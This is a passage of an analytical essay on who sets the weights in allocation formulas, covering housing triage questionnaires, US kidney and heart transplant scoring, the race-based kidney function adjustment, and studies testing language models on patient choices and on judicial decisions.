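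The 2015 version for single adults has a maximum of 17 points. A person gets one point for being 60 or older, one for usually sleeping outdoors, and one for using emergency rooms, ambulances, hospital beds, crisis services, police help or jail cells a combined four or more times in six months. Other questions ask about debts, drug use, mental illness, selling sex, sharing needles, and whether abuse or trauma caused the person's homelessness. People who score 0 to 3 get no housing help. Those who score 4 to 7 are assessed for short-term help with rent, and those who score 8 or more are assessed for permanent housing with support services.

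So the form was a screening test, meant to show who needed a closer look. But places with long waiting lists and few caseworkers used the total to decide who came first, so someone who scored 12 went ahead of someone who scored 9. Nobody had established that the extra three points meant a stronger claim. The liver model at least estimates how much each fact changes the risk of death, whereas the form counts sleeping outdoors as much as sharing needles.

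In *Reliability and validity of the Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool* (2018), Molly Brown and colleagues tested the questionnaire in ordinary use. Scores agreed poorly when the same person answered again or a different interviewer asked the questions. They also failed to predict who would return to homelessness services after being housed, while the type of housing did predict it. A tool might fail to predict returns and still identify people at risk of other harms, such as dying on the street. The poor agreement is harder to excuse, because a fixed formula is only as consistent as its inputs, and these depended on what a tired or frightened person told a stranger that day.

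In *Coordinated Entry Systems: Racial Equity Analysis of Assessment Data*, a report for the consultancy C4 Innovations, Wilkey and colleagues (2019) examined records from communities in Oregon, Virginia and Washington. People of color received lower average scores than white people, which gave them lower priority for housing.

A gap in average scores doesn't prove that the scores were wrong. White people who become homeless might be sicker on average, if it takes more misfortune to push them out of their homes. But there are good reasons to doubt that the answers reflect need. A man who has learned to avoid hospitals and the police gets no points for hospital visits or police contact, however ill he is. A mother who fears losing her children has reason to say no when a stranger asks about drugs. If such fears are more common among Black respondents, they will tend to score lower than white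 respondents with the same need. Anyone who learns how the points work can also say yes more often, while a liver patient can't change a blood test result that way.

In early 2021 OrgCode announced that it would phase out the questionnaire. No single tool has replaced it. Some communities wrote their own questionnaires, while Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, had already switched in 2020 to a statistical model called the Allegheny Housing Assessment. The model uses records the county already holds instead of asking people about their worst experiences. It predicts how likely someone who stays homeless for the next year is to be admitted to hospital for mental illness, to be booked into jail, or to visit emergency rooms at least four times.

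Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024) studied the change from the old questionnaire to the new model in *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*. The questionnaire had tended to give white clients higher scores than Black clients, while the model's scores were similar across the two groups. Yet the researchers found no evidence that the gap in who got housing had narrowed. They attributed this partly to eligibility rules based on factors such as military service and long-term homelessness, which can exclude people whatever their score, and partly to a backup questionnaire used for people whose records are too thin for the model to score.

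### Which faults better data can cure

Wrong predictions are the easiest of these faults to fix. Data from more patients and a sensible choice of year improved the liver model, and a housing score based on county records doesn't depend on who asks the questions. But measuring how long people with failing livers survive without a transplant would require withholding transplants from them, so the half of the score that predicts this will always rest partly on assumption.

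More data can help correct a wrong proxy once people have decided what it should stand for. If the liver scheme should count a patient's whole life rather than five-year survival, twenty years of follow-up would bring it closer to doing so. Quality of life is harder to count because, as PSC Support concedes, nobody has a validated way to measure it for this purpose. Allegheny's jail bookings reflect how the police behave as well as how vulnerable a person is, so a larger set of bookings would only measure the same mixture more precisely.

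Better data can't correct a score that measures the wrong thing. Both housing tools try to measure how badly off people are without help, and neither estimates how much a home would improve matters. The liver scheme's designers tested ranking patients by need in this way and rejected it, because ranking them by the difference between predicted survival with and without a transplant led to fewer deaths and more years of life in simulations. The 2025 review proposes moving the scheme back towards need. That may be right, but new figures haven't exposed a mistake in the designers' simulations. The designers and the reviewers disagree about what patients are owed, and data can tell them roughly how many deaths or lost years of life would result from each answer.

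This disagreement will be hardest to avoid over age. In the invented example, a ranking by need over the next five years still puts the 65-year-old first, because without a transplant she would live 1.8 of those years and the 35-year-old would live 3.9. If age predicts death on the waiting list, giving it less weight will make the predictions worse. Anyone who wants to give age less weight for the younger patient's sake has to argue that her claim is stronger for some reason other than her risk of dying soon.

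## Whose values set the weights? Kidneys, hearts and language models

Anyone who thinks the younger patient has the stronger claim wants her youth to count for more, and somebody must have the right to decide how much more. Suppose A and B need the same kidney. A has waited much longer and scores 90 out of 100 for waiting, but only 40 for the benefit he would get from a transplant. B scores 50 for waiting and 85 for benefit. If waiting makes up a share $w$ of the total score and benefit makes up the rest, then

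$$A = 90w + 40(1-w) = 40 + 50w, \qquad B = 50w + 85(1-w) = 85 - 35w.$$

B leads by 67.5 to 65 when waiting counts for half, and A leads by 70 to 64 when it counts for 60%. They tie at $w = 45/85$, or about 53%.

Better data might show that one of the four scores is wrong, but it can't show whether waiting should count for 50% or 60%. Past decisions don't settle it either. If a committee that added up scores this way gave the kidney to A, it must have counted waiting for more than 53%. We can infer from this what its members valued, but not whether they were entitled to choose between A and B.

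### How the United States rewrote its kidney formula

The US kidney formula is probably the best real example of weights that came out of a public argument. David Robinson recounts its history in *Voices in the Code* (2022) and in a shorter talk for Data & Society, a research institute. In 1984 Congress called for a national computer system to match organs with patients. The network that makes the rules now reserves at least a quarter of its board seats for patients, donors and their families.

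By 2003 the formula was complicated and wasteful. It often gave a healthy young donor's kidney to a much older patient and a worn kidney to a young patient, who would probably need another transplant later. The doctors who wanted to replace it proposed maximising the years of life gained. They measured the gain against survival without a transplant, as the UK liver score does, but with kidneys the gain was larger for younger patients.

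A separate group of analysts simulated the plan and published the results before anyone adopted it. The share of kidneys going to people in their twenties would have risen from 7% to 23%, while the share going to people in their fifties would have fallen by roughly half. Robinson gave these figures to a panel, and Hendrix (2023) published the panel's discussion under the book's title.

In February 2007 hundreds of surgeons, nurses, patients and donors discussed the plan at an airport hotel in Dallas. The first speaker without a medical degree or a doctorate was Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with an inherited disease that slowly destroys the kidneys. He ran marathons and had looked after himself for decades, so his kidneys had lasted into his fifties. He complained that the plan would punish him for not having needed a transplant sooner. His daughters had inherited the disease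 and would face the same penalty.

Grawe's argument is strongest for people like him, who delayed their illness by their own efforts. Others objected more broadly that the plan would favour richer and white patients as well as the young. In the United States, patients who are healthy apart from their kidneys tend to be richer and whiter, and they gain the most years from a transplant. A defender of the plan could answer that a 25-year-old who dies waiting has lived far fewer years than Grawe. The committees nevertheless rejected the plan.

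The second proposal kept each age group's chance of a kidney about the same but changed which kidneys they got. The best 20% of kidneys would go to the youngest and healthiest patients, and the program would match the rest by age, so a patient in her fifties would get a kidney from a donor in his fifties. This proposal failed because it conflicted with the Age Discrimination Act. The third proposal dropped age matching and allocated the other 80% mainly by waiting time. It also counted waiting time from the day a patient first needed dialysis, even if her doctor didn't list her until later, which helped people with poor access to care. This version took effect in December 2014. Total benefit rose, older patients kept most of their access, and the gap in transplant rates between Black and white patients on the list narrowed.

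### What the consultation could authorise

The public clearly changed the formula. Robinson points out that the experts wanted one thing and got something very different, and that many of them are still angry about it. He also told Hendrix's panel about an email in which the chief executive of the United Network for Organ Sharing compared public participation to putting a toddler's crayon drawing on the wall, which may be how some officials see it.

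It is less clear that the people at the meeting could speak for everyone else. Grawe heard about it through a patients' group, and another activist heard because his kidney doctor sat on the policy committee. Patients had to be well enough to travel and able to afford it. Young people whose kidneys had not yet failed had the most to gain from the rejected plan, but they had no reason to be in Dallas. Robinson told Data & Society that the process ended in "earned, mutual acquiescence" rather than consensus, because people were "worn down" until they accepted a compromise they had helped to make. Patients who weren't there had no part in that acquiescence.

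However, no procedure could get the consent of every future patient. A future patient can reasonably ask for a formula she can examine, a forecast of who will gain and lose, and some way to reopen the question. The kidney network publishes its formulas, and the analysts report every year on who gets transplants. This seems enough to give the network the authority to choose between a weight of 50% and 60% for waiting, when reasonable people could support either. The Seattle committee, which worked in secret, had no comparable authority.

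Robinson cites surveys in which the public would put former alcoholics lower on the list for livers, even when they would benefit more from a transplant than the patients ahead of them. He asks whether listening to people makes an answer right or is only a good way of finding the right answer. The distinction matters when the public wants a bad rule. It makes more sense to treat consultation as a way of choosing among defensible rules, within limits that a vote can't remove, rather than as authority for any weights the public prefers. The Age Discrimination Act set such a limit on the second proposal, although matching older patients with older kidneys may not have been so unfair.

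The consultation also authorised only what people had discussed. They argued for ten years about age and benefit but hardly discussed geography. The debate took that long even "after deciding not to address geographic disparity at all", according to a slide deck on organ allocation from OptumHealth Education. The analysts found that the zone where a patient was listed affected her chances more than any other factor that wasn't supposed to matter. In November 2017 Miriam Holman, who needed a lung in New York City, sued because a lung from a nearby donor in New Jersey could go to someone farther away on the New Jersey side. Within a week, a court had forced the network to replace the zones with circles around the donor's hospital.

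People also argued mostly about patients already on the list. A transplant center's selection committee decides who gets onto it, so even a carefully debated formula can't help a patient who is never listed. OpenNotes (2025) describes an article by three doctors who object that patients and their families can't take part in the committees' decisions, and who compare today's committees with the "God Committees" of the 1960s.

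### A weight inside a blood test

Value judgements can also enter through measurements that look purely medical. For years, the formula gave priority to patients whose tissue proteins closely matched the donor's. This was meant to prevent rejection, but these proteins are partly correlated with race. Most donors were white, while kidney failure was about three times as common among Black Americans, so the rule tended to send kidneys to white patients. There was only weak evidence that a partial match helped much. Robinson thinks doctors were tempted to overrate matching because citing a medical fact spared them from saying openly who should come first. The network gave matching less weight over time.

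A second measurement, the estimate of how well a patient's kidneys filter blood, caused trouble for longer. Doctors calculate it from the patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product. Lyden, Miller and colleagues (2024) explain in *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* that the estimate also included an adjustment for race. The adjustment made a Black patient's kidneys appear healthier than those of a non-Black patient with the same creatinine level, age and sex.

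A patient who isn't yet on dialysis must have an estimate below 20 to start earning priority for waiting, according to CU Anschutz, a medical campus in Colorado. Suppose the true figure for two patients is 18 and the adjustment adds 16% for one of them. Her estimate is then almost 21, so only the other patient can start earning priority. She would be behind even if every weight in the published formula were what the public had agreed to.

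In July 2022 the network banned the adjustment. From January 2023 it required transplant programs to identify the Black patients whom the adjustment had held back and apply to restore the waiting time they had lost. That April, Becker's Hospital Review reported, Anthony Randall, who had waited more than five years, sued the network's operator and a hospital affiliate. He wanted to represent 27,500 Black patients in the same position.

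A study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026, measured the effect of the correction. According to HealthDay (2026), 21,119 candidates had received credit for extra waiting time by June 2025, with a median of 1.7 years. Together they got back 51,061 years, an average of about 2.4 years each, so some must have lost far more than the median. The usual wait for a kidney is three to five years, according to the Associated Press, quoted in The Root.

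The researchers compared transplant rates after the policy with the trend before it. Among Black candidates, the policy was associated with an increase of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings. The rate then fell by 0.10 per 1,000 a month, but it fell equally fast for everyone else, so the policy's effect doesn't seem to have been fading. The sudden rise occurred only in the group the policy covered, which is fairly good evidence that the policy caused it.

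A kidney specialist interviewed by ConsultantLive stressed that the correction had not meant taking anything away from others. That is true of the group averages. Black candidates made up 31.1% of those studied, so if the number of kidneys had stayed fixed, the other candidates would have had to lose about

$$5.3 \times \frac{31.1}{68.9} \approx 2.4$$

transplants per 1,000 listings. The study instead estimated a rise of 0.6, which was not statistically significant. HCPLive (2026) mentions a small general increase in transplant rates over the period, which may have hidden a loss. For any particular kidney, though, a patient who moves up still passes somebody. The patient she passes can't fairly demand her old place back, because she had it only through an error about somebody else, but she needs a kidney as much as she did before.

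### What the network owes the patients it passed over

Restoring waiting time is the right remedy for a patient still on the list, because her claim was to her proper place relative to the others, and the extra time gives her roughly that place. But it can't help everyone. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports on 274 Black patients who were eligible at one transplant center. By April 2024, 109 had received extra time, ranging from one month to 21 years. Another 26 already had a transplant, 26 were no longer on the list and nine had died. The remaining 104 lacked the laboratory records needed to prove their case.

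The network can still owe the 26 patients who had a transplant an explanation, and perhaps compensation for any extra months on dialysis. The families of patients who died can get no more than that. Patients without records have a more awkward complaint, because they have to document an injury caused by a formula that their doctors applied. Giving them no extra time estimates their loss at zero, which is surely too low for some of them.

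The network could give a standard credit to everyone without records. But these patients' blood tests were more often done after they had started regular dialysis. Some may have seen a specialist too late to qualify any earlier, and a credit of 1.7 years would move them past people who had actually waited longer. A smaller credit would be a crude compromise, but probably more accurate than none.

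None of this helps people who never got onto a list. According to Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation*, the adjusted estimates also delayed referrals to specialists, and some centers have applied the correction more consistently than others. Khazanchi calls the policy "reparative". It does repair one injury, but it doesn't make up for a referral that came too late or never came.

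### A score that puts sicker heart patients first

In October 2026 *JAMA* published a proposal by Grace Lyden and colleagues for ranking heart transplant candidates. The present US system puts candidates into six levels of urgency. The proposed system would rank them by their estimated risk of dying without a transplant, based on five laboratory results and the use of four devices that support a failing heart. HealthDay (2026) reports that the researchers built and checked the score on about 30,000 patients and tested it on another 8,256.

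The test measured how well each system separates patients who will soon die without a transplant from those who won't. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is roughly the probability that the system ranked a patient who died within the period as more urgent than one who survived it. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The new score averaged 0.807, and the six levels averaged 0.693. Someone could accept this result about prediction and still think urgency should not count at all.

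The researchers then re-ranked the candidates for 45,530 donor hearts. Under the new score, 67% of the patients who received a heart would have ranked lower. The first-ranked patients would also have been sicker. Without a transplant, 15.7% of the candidates ranked first by the new score died within six weeks, compared with 11.2% under the present system, a difference of 45 people per 1,000 hearts.

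These numbers show what the policy would do, but whether it is desirable depends on how much urgency should count. A doctor who cares most about how long patients live after a transplant might worry that the same rise from 11.2% to 15.7% means more hearts would go to people too ill to do well with them.

William Parker, one of the researchers, said that the results strongly suggest the policy "could save even more lives". It might, but judging the policy requires knowing which patients are most likely to die without a heart, how long they survive with one, and what happens to the patients who move down the list and wait longer. If those patients can wait safely, the case for the new score is strong even for someone who cares only about total years of life. If many of them become too ill for surgery, people will have to decide how many later deaths they would accept to prevent earlier ones.

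### Nine language models choose between two patients

The kidney network wrote its weights down, but researchers have to infer a language model's priorities from its answers. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2026, first released in 2025), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues asked nine models which of two patients should get a kidney, using the same choices that people had faced in earlier experiments. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may answer differently.

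The first experiment used 14 pairs of patients who differed in age, how much they drank before their diagnosis, and how many relatives depended on them. Each model went through the pairs 60 times. Like most people, the models usually favoured the younger patient and the lighter drinker. People also tended to favour the patient with more dependents, but Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly chose the one with fewer, and some other models favoured the one with more only when nothing else differed.

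The second experiment made the priorities easier to see. Patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and were healthy or in remission from skin cancer, which made eight kinds of patient and 28 pairs. The 289 human participants generally put age ahead of drinking, but made exceptions when the younger patient both drank heavily and had had skin cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker, so they favored a 70-year-old who had had cancer over a healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily.

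This is a *lexicographic* ordering, in which later criteria matter only when earlier ones are tied, like the letters of words in a dictionary. A decider that put benefit first would give the kidney to B if B scored 41 for benefit and A scored 40, even if A had waited ten years longer. Some philosophers defend such strict priorities for basic rights, but it is hard to see why moderate drinking should have one.

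The models' priorities also depended on how the researchers asked. When each pair was presented in a separate conversation, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from putting drinking first to putting age first. In the same test, when a young heavy drinker faced an old light drinker of equal health, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose whichever patient was labelled "Patient A". A public body could hardly authorise weights that change with how the cases are presented.

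A third set of cases came from research on choices that divide people. When over 90% of people agreed, the models nearly always made the same choice. In the contested cases, most models often chose against the human majority. They gave more weight to the years a patient would gain and the hours the patient would work afterwards, while people gave more weight to waiting time and obesity. Many models also did not let child dependents or lighter drinking make up for a worse criminal record. The researchers had put crimes and working hours on the form, much as the Seattle committee listed occupation and income, and neither the people nor the models could object to their inclusion.

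### Leaving it to a coin

People also left the choice open more often than the models did. When Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin, people used it in all kinds of cases. The models rarely did, and even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which used it most, did so much less often than people. The researchers tried other wordings, such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "I need more information", but most models still picked a patient.

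Models also gave more uniform answers than people did when there was no coin. Across the 14 original pairs, 17.3% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% for the eight models with reported figures. The researchers treat this uniformity as a failure to represent human disagreement.

That is a fair criticism of a model that advises a hospital's ethics committee, because the committee ought to know that one person in six would choose differently. But a model that made the decisions shouldn't reproduce the disagreement by giving one kidney in six to the patient most people would have passed over. Then A might lose only because the model sampled a minority opinion that day. Disagreement should affect the debate over the rule, but once the rule is set, it should treat like cases alike. If people think two claims are too close to call, the rule can set a margin within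 which a lottery decides. The number of decimal places also matters, because rounding the scores creates ties. Robinson recalled to Marketplace that the data scientists who asked him how many to use told him this was a moral question for a wider group than themselves.

### Would training on people's choices help?

If a model's priorities differ from people's, one answer is to train it on people's choices. Dickerson and colleagues used data from 132 people who had each judged 40 pairs of patients. They trained four smaller models on the first 30 choices from each person, 3,960 in all, and tested whether the models could predict the last ten.

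The training worked fairly well. The best model, Qwen 3 14B, improved from predicting 58.0% of the choices to 76.7%, and from 45.2% to 65.8% when the coin was a third option. But more than 60% of the trained models' coin flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and the models missed over 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

A decision tree (a short series of yes-or-no questions) trained on the same data predicted 77.6% of the choices between two patients. Anyone could read such a tree and dispute its rules. For a choice based on three facts about each patient, the language model was therefore harder to inspect and no more accurate.

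More accurate training would still only match the models to these people's choices. Before training, the models favoured the lighter drinker less often than people did. Training largely closed that gap, so the models counted past drinking against patients more often. Many doctors think a patient's past habits should matter only if they affect the outcome, and anyone who shares that view would say the training made the models worse.

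The participants had also never heard from anyone who would lose under their rule. Grawe's speech helped change the outcome of the kidney debate, as did a chart showing how many fewer older people would get transplants. Robinson concluded that debate creates opinions as well as collecting them. A person who quickly chooses a 32-year-old over a 55-year-old on a screen might feel differently about a policy that halves the number of kidneys going to people in their fifties.

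Surveys do have one advantage over the Dallas meeting, because researchers can choose participants at random and include people who could not have flown to Texas. The researchers acknowledge that their participants came mainly from Western, educated and fairly rich populations, but a health service could commission a more representative sample. Asking a random sample seems fairer than relying on a committee of people who happen to know the right doctor.

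Even with a perfect sample, somebody must decide how to combine the answers. Return to A and B, and suppose that 60% of people would count waiting for 55% of the score while the other 40% would count it for 45%. Most people would then put A first. But the average weight on waiting is

$$0.6 \times 55\% + 0.4 \times 45\% = 51\%,$$

which is below the turning point of 53%, so a formula that used the average would put B first. A model trained to give the most common answer would choose A. Both methods use everyone's values, and the survey data can't say which patient should get the kidney.

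A public body could use the survey to propose a weight, publish it with a forecast of who would gain and lose, and let people like Grawe object before it voted. It would have to defend both the weight and its choice between the average and the majority. If a hospital installed the trained model instead, A could learn that the model matched most people's choices about three times in four, but he would have nobody to ask why waiting hadn't counted for more.

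## Do language models decide disputes better than judges?

Nobody can say whether A or B is the right choice until someone decides how much weight to give to waiting. Decisions in lawsuits seem easier to check because a legislature or an earlier court has usually set a rule already. Researchers can give the same cases to judges and to a language model and count how often each follows the rule. In one such comparison, the best models made no mistakes and the judges did little better than chance. People disagree about what that result is worth, because a judge can follow a rule correctly and still do an injustice.

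### A war-crimes appeal

The earliest of these comparisons uses decisions that judges made before ChatGPT existed. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The briefs were invented and concerned one simple question of law. The researchers varied whether an earlier ruling supported the lower court's decision and whether the defendant came across as sympathetic. Each judge saw one of the four resulting versions.

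The earlier ruling, or precedent, had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the rates at which they upheld the lower court differed by 45% between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and did not mention his character.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o the same appeal and found the opposite pattern. Precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not. Law students who had decided the case earlier had behaved much like the model. Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that the chatbot Claude drafted and they lightly edited, describes prompts that asked the model to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and others that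 told it to consider sympathy. Even the answers that acknowledged the sympathetic facts dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

The sample of judges is small. Spamann and Klöhn count 32 judges and Posner and Saran count 31, so there were about sixteen for each defendant, and a gap of 45% is about seven people. Running GPT-4o hundreds of times only measures more precisely how one model decides one case. The original study had also been public for years when OpenAI trained GPT-4o, so the model may have learned from descriptions of it. Spamann and Klöhn also call their precedent "weak". A good judge may give a weak precedent little weight, so GPT-4o, which gave it a lot, was not obviously applying the law more accurately.

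In an April 2026 lecture, Posner suggested that the model behaved this way because language models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions, according to the University of Chicago Law School's report *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones*. The judges in the war-crimes experiment wrote about precedent but not about the defendant. A model trained on many such opinions would learn to decide cases the way judges write about them, which may differ from how judges decide them.

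### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

Posner and Saran's second paper, *Silicon Formalism*, reuses an experiment in which the right answer is easier to identify. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2024) asked 61 federal judges to decide an invented car accident case. Each judge was told to imagine sitting in Wyoming or South Dakota and to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. Wyoming follows an old, simple rule that applies the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota follows a looser standard that applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, often the state where both parties live. The researchers also varied which party was more sympathetic.

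The judges chose the legally correct state 52% of the time. GPT-5, given the same role and choice, was correct 100% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, though some other models did.

A score of 52% could come from guessing or from judges with firm habits. One of the two laws capped damages, and Klerman and Spamann (2021) reported that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require the cap. In *Law Matters Less Than We Thought*, another account of the experiment, Spamann and Klerman (2023) added that judges who should have applied South Dakota's standard tended to follow the older rule. The table shows how two imaginary judges with these habits would score. It assumes that the accident happened in one state and the parties live in the other, and that South Dakota's standard always picks the state where they live.

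| Court and place of accident | Correct result | Judge who always compensates in full | Judge who always applies the law of the accident site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming; accident in the state with the cap | Cap | Wrong | Right |
| Wyoming; accident in the other state | No cap | Right | Right |
| South Dakota; accident in the state with the cap | No cap | Right | Wrong |
| South Dakota; accident in the other state | Cap | Wrong | Wrong |
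| **Share correct** | | **50%** | **50%** |

A judge who tossed a coin would also score 50%, so the overall score can't distinguish a generous judge from an old-fashioned or careless one, although the pattern across the four rows could. The real judges seem to have been a mixture. They showed some bias towards plaintiffs in both states, and they followed the law more often under Wyoming's rule than under South Dakota's standard, though that difference was not statistically significant. The bias towards plaintiffs doesn't seem to be limited to the laboratory, because Klerman, in *Bias in Choice of Law*, found some evidence of it in real vehicle accident cases, in both federal and state courts.

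This is a better test than the war-crimes appeal, but a narrow one. The judges had 50 minutes to answer a technical question of the kind judges often give to a law clerk, and many would surely have done better with a clerk's help and a week to work. Nobody had to decide whether a witness was lying. Posner and Saran also count every departure from the law as an error, though they concede that under a standard like South Dakota's, a judge who reaches an unexpected result may be using discretion the standard allows.

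### Mistakes or justified exceptions

If the judges simply got the law wrong, litigants would do better with GPT-5 on questions like this one. On that reading, in nearly half of the rulings in the accident case, one side lost a legal entitlement because of which judge heard the case.

Posner and Saran's first paper offers the opposite reading, that the apparent weakness of human judges is a strength because they can depart from a rule when following it would have bad results. As evidence that GPT-4o was the worse judge, they point out that it decided like the students, and hardly anyone thinks students make better judges than professionals. Cynthia Norton, a bankruptcy judge in Kansas City, wrote that this argument "cracked us up".

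The fact that students take precedent more seriously than judges do is not a strong argument against taking it seriously. Students would make bad judges because they have never run a trial or questioned a witness, not because they take precedent seriously. Experience also teaches bad habits. If junior doctors washed their hands more often than senior ones, nobody would conclude that hand-washing was a sign of a poor doctor.

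The case for discretion doesn't depend on the students, though. No legislature can foresee every case, and a cap on damages may leave a badly injured woman with a fraction of what she has lost. A judge who finds a way around the cap may be doing her justice. But leniency towards one side in a lawsuit usually comes at the expense of the other, and the driver who hit her is entitled to pay no more than the law requires.

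The judge's silence makes this worse, because a prosecutor reading the opinions in the war-crimes experiment would have found nothing about the defendant's character and so could not have argued that it shouldn't count. The same problem arose when the housing clerk left Nadia's box empty. The exception may have been right, but whoever lost by it had no chance to object. In *Formalism*, Frederick Schauer (1988) urged lawyers to rethink their dislike of strict rule-following, and one reason to take him seriously is that rules settle who has the power to decide. A judge who thinks a cap is unjust and ignores it without saying so has overruled the legislature. Discretion is much easier to defend when the judge writes down the exception and a higher court can examine it.

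The two experiments also differ on whether sympathy affects judges' decisions. In the war-crimes appeal, the more sympathetic defendant did much better. In the accident case, Klerman and Spamann found no evidence that sympathy had any effect. Anyone who thinks judges have a practised sense of when a rule would do harm has to explain why judges responded to a war criminal's good character but not to a sympathetic motorist.

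Troop (2018), in *Why Legal Formalism Is Not a Stupid Thing*, separates the claim that rules can describe what judges do from the claim that judges follow rules when they decide. GPT-5's perfect score supports only the first kind of claim about the model. Posner likewise warns that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision. This makes little practical difference as long as new cases resemble the tested ones, but a perfect record on car accidents in two states is a poor guide to different kinds of cases.

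### How to tell an error from an exception

The simplest test would be to tell the judges who chose Nebraska law that South Dakota's standard required Kansas law, and ask whether they wanted to change their rulings. Those who had made a mistake would presumably do so, while those who had meant to make an exception would stand by their rulings and could be asked why.

Another test would vary how unjust the rule's result is. Suppose judges depart from the law in 48% of cases, and the legal result would be plainly unfair in half of all cases. Judges who departed in 90% of the unfair cases and 6% of the others would be showing excellent judgement, while judges who departed in 48% of both would be showing none. An experiment that reports only the total can't distinguish these possibilities. A panel would have to agree beforehand which results were unfair, without knowing how anyone had ruled.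 The panel would disagree about some cases, and the test would work only for the rest.

Researchers could add facts that nobody thinks should matter, such as a defendant's good looks, and see whether the judges' rulings shift. They could also check whether different judges make exceptions in the same cases. If twenty judges independently refuse to apply a damages cap to the same plaintiff, they are probably responding to something about her case.

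Models should take the same tests. By this standard, a model that always follows the law gets every case where the law is unfair wrong. It would be more useful to test whether a model told to make exceptions for serious injustice makes them in the right cases. Posner and Saran's prompts don't test this, because they asked GPT-4o to give weight to sympathy, and a defendant can be sympathetic even when the rule treats him fairly.

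### The same evidence in a different order

In the accident case, the facts were given. Most courts have to work out the facts from conflicting evidence, and the models have done less well at that.

Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 short criminal cases taken from earlier research on people. They changed the order of the incriminating and exonerating evidence, and sometimes asked for a provisional view of guilt partway through. Neither change should affect the verdict, but both clearly affected GPT-4o's. The effect of the provisional judgement differed somewhat from its effect on people. GPT-5.2 showed similar but weaker effects. Prompts designed to remove the bias helped only a little, and not reliably.

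A model can give the same answer when it gets the same file twice and still change its answer when the pages are in a different order. This would matter in a real dispute, because one side has to present its case first. A court could at least run the model with the evidence in both orders, which it can't do with a judge, who can't forget what she has already heard. If the two rulings matched, the parties would know the order hadn't decided their case, and if not, the court would know it needed another way to decide.

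NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* summarises a study led by the psychologist Pekka Santtila, in which GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged sexual assault cases. The models' judgments varied less than those of human jurors, and the models had a higher threshold for finding a defendant guilty. They also showed some human biases, judging White defendants more harshly and favouring guilt more when the complainant had reported the assault sooner.

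Greater caution doesn't necessarily make verdicts more accurate. A juror who needs more convincing will acquit more innocent people but also more guilty ones, and in these cases a wrong acquittal fails someone who was raped. The models' steadiness also has a drawback. On a jury of twelve, the others may resist one member's prejudice, but if courts everywhere used the same model, its prejudice would affect them all. The summary goes further and describes the models as applying human patterns of thought, because statistical methods developed to explain human bias also fitted the models' answers. That seems too strong, since the fit shows that the answers vary together in a familiar way but doesn't show how the models arrived at them.

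### Contracts, words and citations

Results from tests that use real documents depend heavily on the task. Hoffman's *Contract MadLibs* describes an experiment in which researchers hid one negotiated term in real contracts and offered four possibilities for what it said. Ordinary readers picked the right one about half the time. Law students did a little better, and practising lawyers mostly did better still. Recent language models were right nearly nine times in ten.

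That could help a court fill a gap in a contract. But the parties in a lawsuit are unusual because they disagree about what they agreed to. If Romeo and Abram made an odd bargain, Abram is owed what he was promised under it, and a model that predicts ordinary terms very well may predict theirs wrongly with high confidence. Such a prediction is useful evidence, and the other side should be able to contest it like any other.

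Results are worse when the dispute is about what a word means. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Not ready for the bench*, found models' legal interpretations unstable and poorly matched to people's. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, reviewed experiments in which scholars and judges asked chatbots to interpret contracts and statutes, and concluded that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers.

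Newer models also make mistakes with some legal rules. The current version of *Bye-bye, Bluebook* (2025) tests six of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on the rules American lawyers use for citing sources. Their scores averaged 0.53 on basic case citations and 0.07 on citations to electronic versions of statutes. These rules are notoriously fussy, and citation errors rarely do serious harm. But the rules are written down and have definite answers, and the accident experiment would lead one to expect perfection on that kind of task.

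### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

None of these experiments put a model in a working court. The largest trial that did so gave it to judges in Pakistan as an assistant. Pakistan has fewer than two judges for every 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and had 2.26 million cases pending in 2024. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) describe JudgeGPT, a chatbot they built with the country's judicial academy using OpenAI's GPT-4 models. For each question, it searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes, passes the ten best-matching passages to the model, and cites them in footnotes that the judge can open and check.

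The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges, about half the country's total, to three groups. The last two columns show how much higher each group's average use was than that of the judges without access.

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course | Extra logins | Extra prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in judicial work | 56 | 212 |
| General training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law | 10 | 25 |
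| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law | – | – |

Judges who had the tool but no training in it barely used it. The targeted course consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures, with practical assignments and repeated warnings about invented citations.

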